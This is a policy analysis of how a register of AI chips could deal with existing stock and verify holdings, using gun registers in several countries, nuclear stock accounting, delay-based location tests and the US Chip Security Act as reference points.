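Even if every sale must be reported, a new register starts out empty. Tens of millions of AI chips are already in use, and their owners will have nothing to report until they sell or move them. Items already in private hands when a regime begins are called existing stock, and governments have usually dealt with them in one of four ways.

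| Remedy | What existing owners must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Register by a set date | Anyone who misses it has a reason to hide |
| Amnesty | Register late, or register an unlawful item, without punishment | Owners must trust the promise, and may wait for the next amnesty |
| Exemption | Nothing | The record never covers the old items |
| Registration at the next sale | Nothing until they sell | Slow when items rarely change hands |

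A government can also buy the items back, as Australia did with guns in 1996 and 1997. The US register of machine guns and silencers, which began in 1934, has used both a deadline and an amnesty.

### The National Firearms Act: a tax with a register attached

Congress passed the National Firearms Act in June 1934, after the gang violence of Prohibition. The Act put a $200 tax, nearly $5,000 in today's money, on making or transferring machine guns, silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and some easily concealed weapons. Congress dropped ordinary pistols and revolvers from the bill, so the Act never covered most households' guns. ATF's *National Firearms Act* acknowledges that the law had an underlying purpose unrelated to revenue. But the Supreme Court upheld it in 1937 as a use of Congress's power to tax, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress zeroed out the gun tax*.

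People who already had such weapons got sixty days to register them with the local tax collector. Officials were not strict about the deadline. The gun magazine Recoil describes a silencer that an Oklahoma tax office registered, free of tax, on 14 December 1934. The office stamped the owner's form even though the deadline had passed more than two months earlier and the form did not comply with the Act.

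The Act had a more serious flaw, which took over thirty years to reach the Supreme Court. Someone who had made or acquired a weapon in line with the Act's other rules did not have to register it again, because those rules had already produced a record. The duty to register therefore fell mostly on people who had broken one of the rules. They had to send the Treasury their name, their address and where they usually kept the gun. Registering gave prosecutors evidence that they had broken the earlier rule, and failing to register was itself a crime.

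In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this violated the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination. The government argued that some people could register safely, such as someone who had found an abandoned gun. The Court agreed but thought such people uncommon, so it left the Act standing and gave anyone who properly claimed the privilege a full defence. It also refused to preserve the duty to register by restricting how officials could use the information. In practice, the government could no longer punish many of the people it most wanted to register for failing to do so.

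### The amnesty of 1968 and the closure of 1986

Congress rewrote the Act later that year. Makers and importers now register each new weapon, and a seller applies to register it to the buyer before handing it over. The buyer supplies fingerprints and a photograph but registers nothing. Congress also barred prosecutors from using a registration as evidence of an earlier or simultaneous offence. In United States v. Freed (1971), which concerned unregistered hand grenades, the Supreme Court upheld the new rules. Justice Douglas wrote that the buyer's information "makes him the lawful, not the unlawful, possessor". The Court also held that prosecutors did not have to prove that the defendants knew the grenades were unregistered.

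Congress provided a 30-day amnesty, ending on 1 December 1968, during which anyone who already owned a weapon could register it without consequence. After that, an unregistered weapon was contraband that nobody could ever register, and its owner had to surrender it, according to *The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives' National Firearms Registration and Transfer Record*, an audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

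This gave late owners no lawful way to keep their weapons. A family that discovers a machine gun a grandfather brought home from the war can either give it up or hide it, and if they hide it, the register stays inaccurate. Shea, writing in the collectors' magazine Small Arms Review, argues for a new 90-day amnesty, this time well advertised. The 1968 law allows officials to hold further amnesties of that length, but they have never held another general one. Shea has an interest in the outcome, since registration would turn contraband into valuable property, but the complaint about a single short window is fair.

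In May 1986 Congress banned civilians from possessing machine guns, except those already lawfully possessed. Existing owners could keep theirs or sell them to approved buyers. This left a stock of about 176,000 machine guns that civilians can trade but that cannot grow, and many of these guns now cost tens of thousands of dollars. Old chips would not gain value this way for long, because newer ones soon outperform them.

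### Errors that can make an owner a criminal

The register records each weapon, the date of registration and the name and address of the person entitled to have it, according to ATF's *Registration of NFA Firearms*. Because it is a crime to possess a weapon that is not registered to you, a missing entry can make a lawful owner look guilty. Letters to Congress and the Inspector General about this risk were one reason for the 2007 audit.

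They had grounds for concern. In a 1995 training broadcast, Thomas Busey, then head of the ATF branch that keeps the register, told staff that the error rate had been 49 to 50 percent a year earlier and had since fallen below 8 percent. The higher figure probably includes minor typing mistakes. The 2007 audit found that applications were being processed faster, but that "management and technical deficiencies" still caused inaccuracies (quoted by the news site beSpacific, 2007). Larson, a long-standing critic, considers the register proven unreliable and has asked Congress to consider another amnesty to correct it.

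ATF can find mistakes in its register when it inspects dealers. Prince Law's *OIG Documents Reveal Issues with the ATF's National Firearms Registration* (2017) explains that, before an inspection, inspectors can print the register's list of what the dealer should have and compare it with the stock. Private owners don't get these inspections, and their main protection is the approved form they received with the weapon. A chip register should likewise give owners a signed receipt for each entry, and an official who finds an entry missing should have to ask for the receipt before alleging an offence.

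### What happened when the tax fell to zero

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to remove silencers and short-barrelled guns from the Act. The measure was part of a budget bill, and the Senate's special procedure for that bill allowed only provisions closely related to money. According to *Federal Judge Strikes Down NFA Registration for Suppressors and SBRs*, the Senate's parliamentarian ruled out the deregulation but allowed the tax cut. From 1 January 2026 the tax was therefore zero on everything the Act covers except machine guns and "destructive devices" such as grenades, though the duty to register remained.

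The register had survived a different challenge in August 2025, when a federal appeals court upheld a Louisiana man's conviction for possessing an unregistered silencer. The court treated the Act as a licensing scheme that must approve any qualified applicant, and presumed that such schemes are compatible with the right to bear arms, according to Bearing Arms' *Fifth Circuit Upholds Man's Conviction for Unregistered Suppressor* (2025).

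The next plaintiffs argued instead that Congress could not use its taxing power to require registration when the tax was $0. On 5 August 2026 Judge James Wesley Hendrix in Texas agreed, as Halbrook (2026) explains in *$0 Tax Left NFA with No Constitutional Basis*. The judgment protected only the plaintiffs and, in some cases, their members and customers. The Justice Department told Congress in September that it would not appeal, and sources told CBS News that President Trump had ordered the department not to.

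On 9 October ATF went much further than the judgment and stopped enforcing the registration rules for these items nationwide. *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns* (Durkin Richer, 2026) reports an exception for buyers in about 15 states whose own laws depend on the federal process. ATF's director said a patchwork of rules would have been confusing. Buyers still fill in the ordinary gun-purchase form and pass a background check. Lickenbrock (2026) reports that ATF will otherwise run the registration system for these items "on a voluntary basis", in *ATF Stops Enforcing National Firearms Act*, written for Everytown, which opposes the change.

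The policy leaves the registration requirements in law, as The Dispute Index's *Was ATF right to stop enforcing registration requirements for silencers* (2026) points out. A later administration could try to enforce them again, but it would face a new stock of unregistered silencers whose owners had relied on official advice, and would probably need another amnesty.

A chip register would be vulnerable in the same way if its legal basis were a fee or tax that a later Congress could set to zero. Export controls and the power to regulate commerce look like more secure bases. But no legal basis would protect the register from an administration that chose not to enforce it.

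### Canada: most owners complied, but the costs were far higher than promised

Canada has registered handguns since 1934. In December 1989 a man murdered 14 women at the École Polytechnique in Montreal with a semi-automatic rifle he had bought legally. Six years later Parliament passed the Firearms Act, which extended registration to ordinary rifles and shotguns (long guns). Owners needed a licence by January 2001 and had to register their long guns by January 2003, though the government gave some owners extra time.

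Canada's register held over 7 million long guns by the end of 2011. The government had estimated from a survey that Canadians owned about 8 million guns of all kinds, which would mean that most owners complied. Critics thought Canadians owned many more. The government had no production records to settle the question, since many of the guns were decades old and had come from abroad. A government registering AI chips can get most of the total count from manufacturers.

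In 1995 Canada's Department of Justice told Parliament that the firearms programme would cost C$119 million and collect C$117 million in fees, a net cost of C$2 million. In December 2002 the Auditor General, Sheila Fraser, reported that it would cost more than C$1 billion by 2004–05 and collect about C$140 million. Her strongest objection was that the department had not kept Parliament informed.

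The estimate had assumed that owners would fill in simple forms, that provinces would help run the programme and that fees would pay for nearly all of it. Several provinces refused to take part, and officials had to process forms with many mistakes. The government cut or refunded fees to encourage people to register. It also kept changing the computer system, which contractors had started to build before the rules were final. Fraser found that a programme meant to concentrate on high-risk owners had ended up closely regulating all owners.

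These totals include licensing as well as registration, and most of the money went on setting the programme up. In 2010 police estimated that ending long-gun registration would save less than C$5 million a year. The register had become fairly cheap to run by then, but the cost overrun was a powerful argument against it. In her second report, in 2006, Fraser had also criticised the agency in charge for failing to show what the programme did for public safety.

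Canada's Parliament abolished the long-gun register in April 2012 and ordered the government to destroy the records. Handguns and other restricted guns still had to be registered. Quebec went to court to keep its share of the long-gun data, lost five to four in the Supreme Court of Canada in 2015, and then built its own register. Owners had to register their guns again. By the January 2019 deadline, they had registered only about a fifth of the province's estimated 1.6 million long guns.

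The federal government also needed the data when, in May 2020, it banned some 1,500 models of what it called assault-style firearms. It no longer had a list of who owned those that had counted as ordinary long guns. Opponents of the register had always feared that a government would use it to find the owners of guns it had banned. Since 2022 gun shops have had to keep records of long-gun sales for 20 years, which restores part of the record but leaves it with dealers, as in the United States.

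A government setting up a chip register could repeat Canada's mistake of ordering software before settling the rules. It could instead start with a shared spreadsheet format and a few dozen companies, then pay for a larger system once it knows what people get wrong.

### Australia: eight registers and a long attempt to join them

Before 1996 some Australian states registered all guns and others did not. In April of that year a gunman murdered 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within two weeks the federal, state and territory governments had agreed to require a licence for every owner and registration for every gun. They also banned most semi-automatic rifles and bought back about 640,000 guns, funded by a temporary rise in a health levy. Compensation gave owners a reason to come forward that a deadline alone would not have. Since July 2021 a permanent national amnesty has let anyone hand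 in an unregistered gun without being prosecuted for having it.

Each of Australia's eight states and territories kept its own gun register. Police had systems for sharing the data, but formats differed and updates could be slow. After the murder of two police officers and a neighbour at Wieambilla in Queensland in December 2022, governments agreed to build a National Firearms Register that would track each gun in near real time. The federal government set aside A$161 million over four years, and governments planned to finish the register by mid-2028.

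In December 2025 two gunmen murdered 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. One of them had a licence and six registered guns. The next day Australian governments agreed to speed up work on the national gun register, limit the number of guns one person may own and tighten licensing. Australia was still building the register in 2026, thirty years after its states agreed to register every gun. If countries start chip registers in different formats, combining them later could take longer than the useful life of the chips.

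### When registers grow and when they shrink

The four countries' gun registers have all changed a great deal since they began.

| Country | Start | Growth | Cutback |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1934: machine guns, silencers, short-barrelled guns | 1968: grenades and other destructive devices; 2023: many pistols with shoulder braces | Court vacated the 2023 rule; in 2026 ATF stopped enforcing registration for most types of item |
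| Canada | 1934: handguns | 1995: all rifles and shotguns | 2012: most rifles and shotguns removed |
| Australia | Differed by state | 1996: all guns in every state; from 2023: a national register | None nationally |
| New Zealand | 1920: all guns | 2020: law for a new register of all guns | 1930: shotguns; 1983: most other long guns |

Registers usually grow after a shock, such as a massacre or a wave of gang violence, makes a broader register politically possible. Officials already have forms and staff to build on. They extend the register to new items, as Canada did with its gun register in 1995. They may also collect new data, such as the fingerprints that American buyers have to supply, and they find new uses for the data they hold, as when Canadian police looked up addresses in the gun database before answering calls.

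Three of the four countries have cut their gun registers back, and New Zealand did so twice, which contradicts gun-rights advocates' frequent claim that registers always grow. Their claim that registration leads to confiscation has some support in Australia, where bans in 1996 took guns that some states had already registered. Williams (2026), in *Threat to American Freedom*, published by the America First Policy Institute, calls the 1934 Act a stepping stone towards registering all guns but also says that gun-rights advocates kept it to a few types of weapon. The permitted uses of a register's data can also narrow. Before 1968 the Treasury could pass American registrations to police and prosecutors, but Congress then restricted their use as evidence.

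Registers covering millions of ordinary people are generally hard to sustain unless the public can see a benefit. Canada stopped registering hunting rifles but still registers handguns. The United States still enforces registration for machine guns, which few people own, but has stopped enforcing it for silencers, which have become a common purchase. New Zealand gave up its old gun register mainly because its records were bad and too expensive to repair.

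The American rule on shoulder braces shows how quickly an attempt to expand a register can fail. In January 2023 ATF reclassified most braced pistols as short-barrelled rifles. Owners who wanted to keep them in that form had until 31 May to apply for registration. ATF had estimated that there were about 3 million braced pistols, but it received only about 255,000 applications, even though it had waived the tax. Some of the owners who didn't apply had complied by removing the brace, but many were waiting for the courts. A federal court vacated the rule, and in 2025 ATF had to ask applicants whether they wanted to withdraw their applications.

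Chip registration would burden few voters, so it is less likely to provoke the kind of opposition that ended Canada's register. The resistance would come from some of the world's richest companies, which can lobby and sue. The register is also likely to grow, since a government that begins by registering data-centre chips after a smuggling scandal may soon want to know about networking equipment, tenants and training runs. If Congress wants a narrow register, it should state in the law what officials may use the data for and require a new vote to expand the register.

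### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

A government could register only new chips and ask nothing of existing owners. Whether this works depends on how fast the older chips become less important, which a simple model can estimate.

Suppose that a register starts with a stock of computing power S, none of it registered. Each year the total grows by a factor g, and a share r of the old chips retires. After t years, S(1 − r)^t of the old computing power is left out of a total of S × g^t. If every new chip is registered, the unregistered share is:

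((1 − r) / g)^t

If the stock triples each year and a tenth of old chips retire, the unregistered share after two years is (0.9 / 3)², or 9 percent. Guns last for generations, and their number grows slowly. With growth of 4 percent a year and retirement of 1 percent, about 61 percent of guns would still be unregistered after ten years, and the share would take 47 years to fall to a tenth.

The total stock of chips probably won't triple each year. If sales keep doubling about every nine months, as Epoch AI estimates they have, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate, by a factor of about 2.5 a year (2^(12/9)).

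| Case | g | r | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, stock triples each year | 3 | 0.1 | 30% | 9% | 0.2% |
| Chips, sales double every nine months | 2.5 | 0.1 | 36% | 13% | 0.6% |
| Chips, growth slows sharply | 1.5 | 0.1 | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| Guns | 1.04 | 0.01 | 95% | 91% | 78% |

Growth in the number of chips lowers the unregistered share much more than the retirement of old chips does. At the current growth rate, the unregistered share after two years is about 16 percent if no old chips retire, and 10 percent if a fifth of them retire each year. Requiring registration at the next sale helps a little. If 15 percent of the remaining old chips changed hands each year and their buyers registered them, the unregistered share after two years would be 9 percent instead of 13 percent.

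But a small share can still be a great deal of computing power. The world's stock in December 2026 is perhaps 40 million H100-equivalents. If a register of only new chips began now, about 32 million of those would still be running and unregistered after two years, more than 18 times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Those chips would be no less capable than they are today, so a regulator worried about what a given amount of computing power can do, and not only about a lead over a rival country, would have to register them.

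The model also measures computing power rather than the number of chips, which grows more slowly because new chips are faster. If that number grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, a quarter of all chips would still be unregistered after two years. Inspectors looking for smuggled chips deal with individual machines, so they would keep coming across old unregistered chips for longer than the share of computing power implies.

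Not every new chip will be registered. If 5 percent of new computing power escaped registration, the total unregistered share would be 17 percent after two years and would never fall below 5 percent. The chips that escape would also be concentrated among smugglers and in countries outside the regime. Old chips may also end up with owners who are harder to inspect, since a large cloud company that replaces its A100s is likely to sell them to smaller firms.

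### A plan for existing chips

The four remedies would work better if combined according to the size of the owner. The five US hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and a law could give them 60 days to submit their lists. If they did, and all new chips were registered, the unregistered share would start at 29 percent and, at the current rate of growth, fall below 4 percent after two years.

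Nvidia and other chip designers could hand over the serial numbers of past shipments and the name of each chip's first buyer. The register would start with these as provisional entries, and each buyer would have to confirm that it still had the chips or name the company that bought them. This would be a big advantage over the Canadian and New Zealand gun registers, which depended on owners to come forward. Some old sales records will be missing, especially for servers that passed through several resellers, so smaller companies might need a year to answer.

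People with a few gaming cards could be exempt until they sold the cards to a business that had to report. Anyone with a larger holding should have to register by the deadline, even if the chips are old, because a general exemption for old chips would let smugglers pass off new arrivals as old stock. Manufacturing dates would expose some of these false claims, but they wouldn't reveal that an old chip was bought last week.

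A company that discovers it has bought diverted chips will keep quiet or sell them on if registering them means prosecution. In the United States, an individual trader can claim the privilege against self-incrimination that protected Haynes, but a company cannot. The law could give companies and individuals the protection that Congress created in 1968, which bars officials from using an entry as evidence against the person who files it. Investigators could still use the entry to find the supplier, which is usually more valuable than punishing the last buyer.

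Late registration should stay possible after the deadline, with a fine that rises each month. The 1968 amnesty closed after 30 days, and honest latecomers then had nothing to gain by reporting. If an amnesty never ends, owners lose nothing by waiting, but a rising fine gives them a reason to register sooner. For a large undeclared holding, the fine should also depend on the value of the chips.

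## Checking the records against the chips

Once owners have registered their chips, an authority has to check that the entries are true and stay true. An owner may sell chips but leave them on the register or report them as scrapped. Inspectors can catch this by counting the chips at a site, and a computer elsewhere can test how far away a chip is.

### Stock accounting

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses a method much like a shop's stocktaking. The operator of a nuclear plant records everything that enters and leaves. Periodically, usually once a year, it measures what is on the site, and inspectors verify a sample of the measurements. They then work out the material unaccounted for:

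material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

Suppose a data centre opens the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and removes 700. It should have 11,300, but inspectors count 11,240:

10,000 + 2,000 − 700 − 11,240 = 60

The 60 missing chips are about 0.5 percent of the total and are worth about $2 million at the H100's release price. Someone may have stolen or smuggled them, or a technician may have sent faulty modules for repair without recording it. With serial numbers, the inspectors can tell which chips are missing and ask when each last worked.

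A result of zero would not prove that the records are accurate. If the owner had secretly sold the 60 chips and reported 760 removals instead of 700, the sum would still balance. Someone outside the company therefore needs to check each figure.

| False figure | What it hides | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock too low | Chips already on the site | The previous closing count |
| Receipts too low | Chips that arrived | Sellers' reports |
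| Removals too high | Chips that left unlawfully | Buyers' confirmations, or the scrapped modules |
| Closing stock too high | Chips that have gone | The inspectors' own count |

Scrapping is the weak point in the records because no buyer confirms it. An authority could require owners to return dead modules to the maker, or to keep them until an inspector has read their serial numbers.

Chips are easier to count than much nuclear material. Inspectors can count a reactor's fuel assemblies one by one, but a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel handles liquids and powders, which they have to weigh and sample. A large plant can separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year, so a measurement error of 1 percent is 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. Material also sticks to the equipment, and at a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, about 70 kilograms of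 plutonium had built up by 1994. Chips can be counted one by one, so if the records are complete and the count is careful, the two should match exactly.

In other ways, chips are harder to check than nuclear material. An H100 card fits in a rucksack and gives off no radiation that a detector at a border could pick up. Technicians also replace chips routinely. If 5 percent of the modules in a data centre with 10,000 chips fail each year, repairs alone cause 500 removals and 500 receipts a year. The IAEA can put a tamper-evident seal on a container to avoid measuring its contents again, but servers can't stay sealed because technicians have to open them. Counting chips in person may also require switching off machines that customers are paying to use.

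### How many chips an inspector has to check

Inspectors rarely need to look at every chip. If a fraction f of the chips on the list is missing, a chip picked at random is present with probability 1 − f. The probability that n such chips are all present is (1 − f)^n, so the probability of finding at least one missing is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of the chips are missing, an inspector needs 299 checks to have a 95 percent chance of noticing.

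| Share missing | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of checks inspectors need depends on the share of chips that is missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. At a site with 100,000 chips, 299 checks cover only 0.3 percent of the stock but give a 95 percent chance of noticing that 1 percent of it, or 1,000 chips, is gone. To have the same chance of noticing that just 100 chips are gone, inspectors would need almost 3,000 checks there, against about 300 at a site with 10,000 chips. A careful smuggler would therefore take chips from a large site. If each check takes 15 minutes, 299 checks would take an inspection team nearly two working weeks.

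The formula assumes that the inspector picks serial numbers at random from the register. Checking whichever servers are convenient can greatly reduce the chance of finding a loss, because chips tend to disappear a whole server at a time. An inspector who opens 38 servers and reads all eight modules in each has checked 304 chips. But if the missing 1 percent disappeared as whole servers, those count as only 38 independent checks, and the chance of finding a loss is 32 percent. Checking one module in each of 299 servers brings the chance back to 95 percent.

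The figure of 299 checks is also only enough if the inspector always recognises a missing chip. If an owner puts dummy modules in the empty slots and checking a dummy has only an 80 percent chance of exposing it, the inspector needs 373 checks.

The weakest assumption is that the owner has no time to prepare. Suppose a company has registered 10,000 chips at each of two data centres but has secretly sold 1,000 from each. If it hears a week ahead that inspectors are coming to one site, it can bring in 1,000 chips from the other. Those chips would fill 125 servers, which would fit on a couple of lorries. Even a complete count of the inspected site would then find nothing wrong. Inspectors can prevent this by arriving unannounced and visiting both sites at once, or by recording serial numbers and comparing them between visits.

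Surprise visits can each cover just a few chips if they are repeated. An inspector who checks 25 chips each month has a 22 percent chance of noticing on any one visit that 1 percent of the chips are missing, but a 95 percent chance over a year if they stay missing. Travel would make twelve visits a year expensive, so remote methods are better suited to frequent checks.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

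A chip that can sign messages with a secret key can also help to show where it is. A computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a new random number and times how long the signed reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so:

greatest possible distance = 300 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

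A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The real distance is usually much shorter, because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre, cables follow indirect routes and the chip takes time to sign. An owner can add delay, which makes the chip seem farther away than it is, but cannot remove any to make it seem closer.

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out both. The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply within one millisecond to rule out China, and network equipment and the signing itself could easily take that long.

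A slow reply proves little, since the cause may be a busy network. The server should repeat the test many times and keep the fastest result.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that companies could add such a delay test to chips through software alone. It estimated that setting up the system and maintaining it for several years would probably cost less than $1 million, which is about the price of 30 H100s. That estimate does not include investigating the results. Satellite positioning is much more precise, but IAPS considers it easier to fake, and enforcing export controls does not require that much precision. IAPS recommends combining delay tests with a central chip register, which would supply the location to compare with each result.

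The test shows that a chip's key is within a certain distance at a certain moment, but not who owns or uses the chip. If a cloud company secretly sells servers to a smuggler's front company in the same city, the replies stay the same until the servers leave the city. A server in Malaysia also gives the same reply whether its tenant is a local bank or a developer in China. If someone manages to extract the key, a computer in Malaysia can reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

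A chip in a crate or without a network connection can't reply. A smuggler has no reason to let a stolen chip reply either, so the authority has to treat a long silence as a warning. Most silences will have harmless causes. If 10 million chips abroad were each tested once a day, and one in a thousand failed because of a repair or a network fault, there would be 10,000 alarms a day. Officials would have to look for patterns, such as 500 chips at one address going silent in the same week.

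### Comparing the methods

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared the available methods in a study published in October 2026. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they judged each one on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay tests met all four criteria.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness | Met CSET's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
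| Physical inspection | An inspector examines chips on site | Cost, and the need for access | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips to an inspector | Shows little about where they normally run | No |
| Video inspection | The owner films the chips | Staged or faked footage | No |
| Inventory software | A program reports which chips are installed | The owner may alter the reports | No |
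| Satellite positioning | A receiver works out its position | False signals, and poor reception indoors | No |
| Network topology | The chip's network connections suggest its place | The owner may reroute traffic | No |
| Signal delay | A server times the chip's replies | Needs a connection and a nearby server | Yes |

The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay tests. The number of scenarios overstates the strength of this evidence, because they all came from one model and share its assumptions about how the tests would perform. But the result is plausible, because testing one more chip costs almost nothing once the system exists, while an inspector has to travel to each site.

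Feldgoise also said that delay tests had serious limitations, and CSET wants to keep physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. CSET recommends that BIS at first accept any method that meets the four criteria. Feldgoise thinks location checks would raise smugglers' costs, but nobody can know exactly how much smuggling this would deter.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), an IAPS guide to methods that could be in use within about a year, similarly suggests using delay tests first and ordering a live video tour or a visit when something looks wrong. Delay tests are relatively cheap and nearly continuous, though they reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A video tour directed by an auditor is cheaper than a physical inspection, but the owner might stage it or use AI to generate the footage. The guide recommends physical inspections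 only for high-risk exports because they need so much labour.

Chips cannot respond while in transit, so they need some other check. US officials have hidden tracking devices in selected shipments that they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). However, a tracker shows the location of the box rather than the chip, and it is useless once a smuggler finds it.

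Avellar pairs location checks with checks on the customer. Before a sale, an exporter can search company filings for hidden links to a banned buyer and compare the buyer's declared use of the chips with its known business. For example, a small furniture company that orders 2,000 H100s would need to explain why it wants them. These checks can stop a bad sale, but they do not show what happens to the chips afterwards.

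### Who would do the checking

BIS has limited capacity for site visits. Avellar blames the agency's small budget and outdated technology for its difficulties with existing checks. The Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, which would still not be enough, according to the guide. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls the agency's resources "extremely constrained" and says this has made cracking down on smuggling almost impossible. Officials also need the host government's consent for visits abroad, as Commerce discovered when it tried to visit exported computers in China in the 1990s.

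Private auditors could make some of the visits. Avellar proposes that BIS consider accrediting independent firms, since no accreditation system exists yet. An auditor that the chip owner chooses and pays may hesitate to report problems, so BIS would do better to assign auditors and repeat some of their checks itself.

Nvidia already runs its own checking system, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. The tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and would become compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*). BIS can use the records in its audits. Nvidia also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after shipment, and created the post of chief compliance officer,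 who will report to Huang and the board.

This is a large change for a company that had opposed tighter controls, but 100,000 GPUs is only about 1 percent of the AI chips Nvidia had shipped by the end of 2025. The new rule will cover the right kind of company. Under it, Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company, would presumably have had to use the tool, and Nvidia could have noticed much earlier that Megaspeed's chips were missing.

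The new rule doesn't cover distributors, resellers or ordinary businesses. Nvidia would also have the same conflict of interest as it would in keeping a register, so BIS should receive the raw results directly and send its own surprise tests. BIS should also check how the tool determines location, since CSET judged that inventory software was not secure enough.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would let the US government require such checks. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsored the bill in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in the Senate that month, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

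The original House text of Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on controlled AI chips before export. Export licence holders would have had to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. Commerce would also have studied further measures, including ways to check what chips compute and to change how smuggled chips function.

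Later versions are more cautious. A draft amendment from August 2025 kept location verification but extended the deadline to one year (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to *HR-3447-119*, a page that tracks the bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, offered a longer version for the annual defence bill.

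| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 180 days | One year, with a report to Congress after 210 days and draft rules after 270 |
| Main duty | Location verification before export | A "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination |
| Methods | Commerce decides | Site audits, statements by trusted companies, delay tests, or others that Commerce accepts |
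| Reports of diversion | Compulsory for licence holders | Commerce may require reports of failed checks |
| Record of chips | Commerce may keep one | Commerce may keep one |
| Who supplies data for the record | Licence holders | Anyone involved, from designer to distributor |
| Waiver | None | Allowed, with 30 days' notice to Congress |

The Act would be the closest thing in US law to a chip register because it would let Commerce keep a record of chips. Under both versions, the record may include each chip's location and "current end-user". Commerce could separately verify who owns a chip, but neither version lists the owner as part of the record. The user may matter more for export control, but a register meant to hold owners responsible would need to name both the owner and the user.

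Commerce could also decide not to keep a record at all. Any record it did keep would leave out most of the world's AI computing power, because the June text doesn't direct Commerce to apply the rules to chips in the United States. The text also doesn't direct Commerce to require changes to hardware, or a kill switch that could turn a chip off remotely. Chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres are exempt, so a warehouse full of gaming cards might not be covered.

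Chips already abroad are a further problem, because the duty to have a security mechanism applies when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A server already running in Malaysia could stay there without one. Commerce's power to verify and record exported chips is broader and could arguably cover these servers. If the mechanism is only software, Nvidia could also add it to many older chips in an update.

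A US cloud company that keeps secure control of its chips abroad could comply by periodically stating that it can account for all of them. This would spare Amazon and Microsoft a lot of work, and they are unlikely to smuggle chips. But stock accounting is supposed to test owners' records, and this statement would be one of those records. Commerce could accept the statement and still check a random sample of the chips.

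### Objections and replies

The chip industry's main objection is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him that tracking was feasible. *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Foster recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this. Still, its decision two and a half weeks later to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for many customers is hard to reconcile with the claim that tracking cannot work. The association is right that nobody has tested the tool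 at that scale, and it may not stop a determined smuggler even if honest customers accept it.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore might be serving a US company's regional customers or might belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same. This is a good reason to combine location checks with a record of owners and large tenants, but a weaker reason to do without them. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as saying that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export. Even a test that showed only which chips had left Singapore would give investigators a list of addresses to visit.

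Another critic, CSIS, asks whether technical controls can replace enforcement by institutions, and whether foreign buyers will still trust US technology that has such controls built in. Avellar says the controls cannot replace enforcement, and that officials have to investigate suspicious results and punish violations. On trust, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that delay tests protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. The test reveals only roughly where a chip is and that it is switched on, but the bill would also allow a record of every end user, which would reveal considerably more.

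The Action Fund also argues that verification would help exporters. Without it, BIS must either restrict sales broadly, which pushes buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve more sales and accept more smuggling. The June text would have Commerce consider looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms, but would not require it to adopt any.

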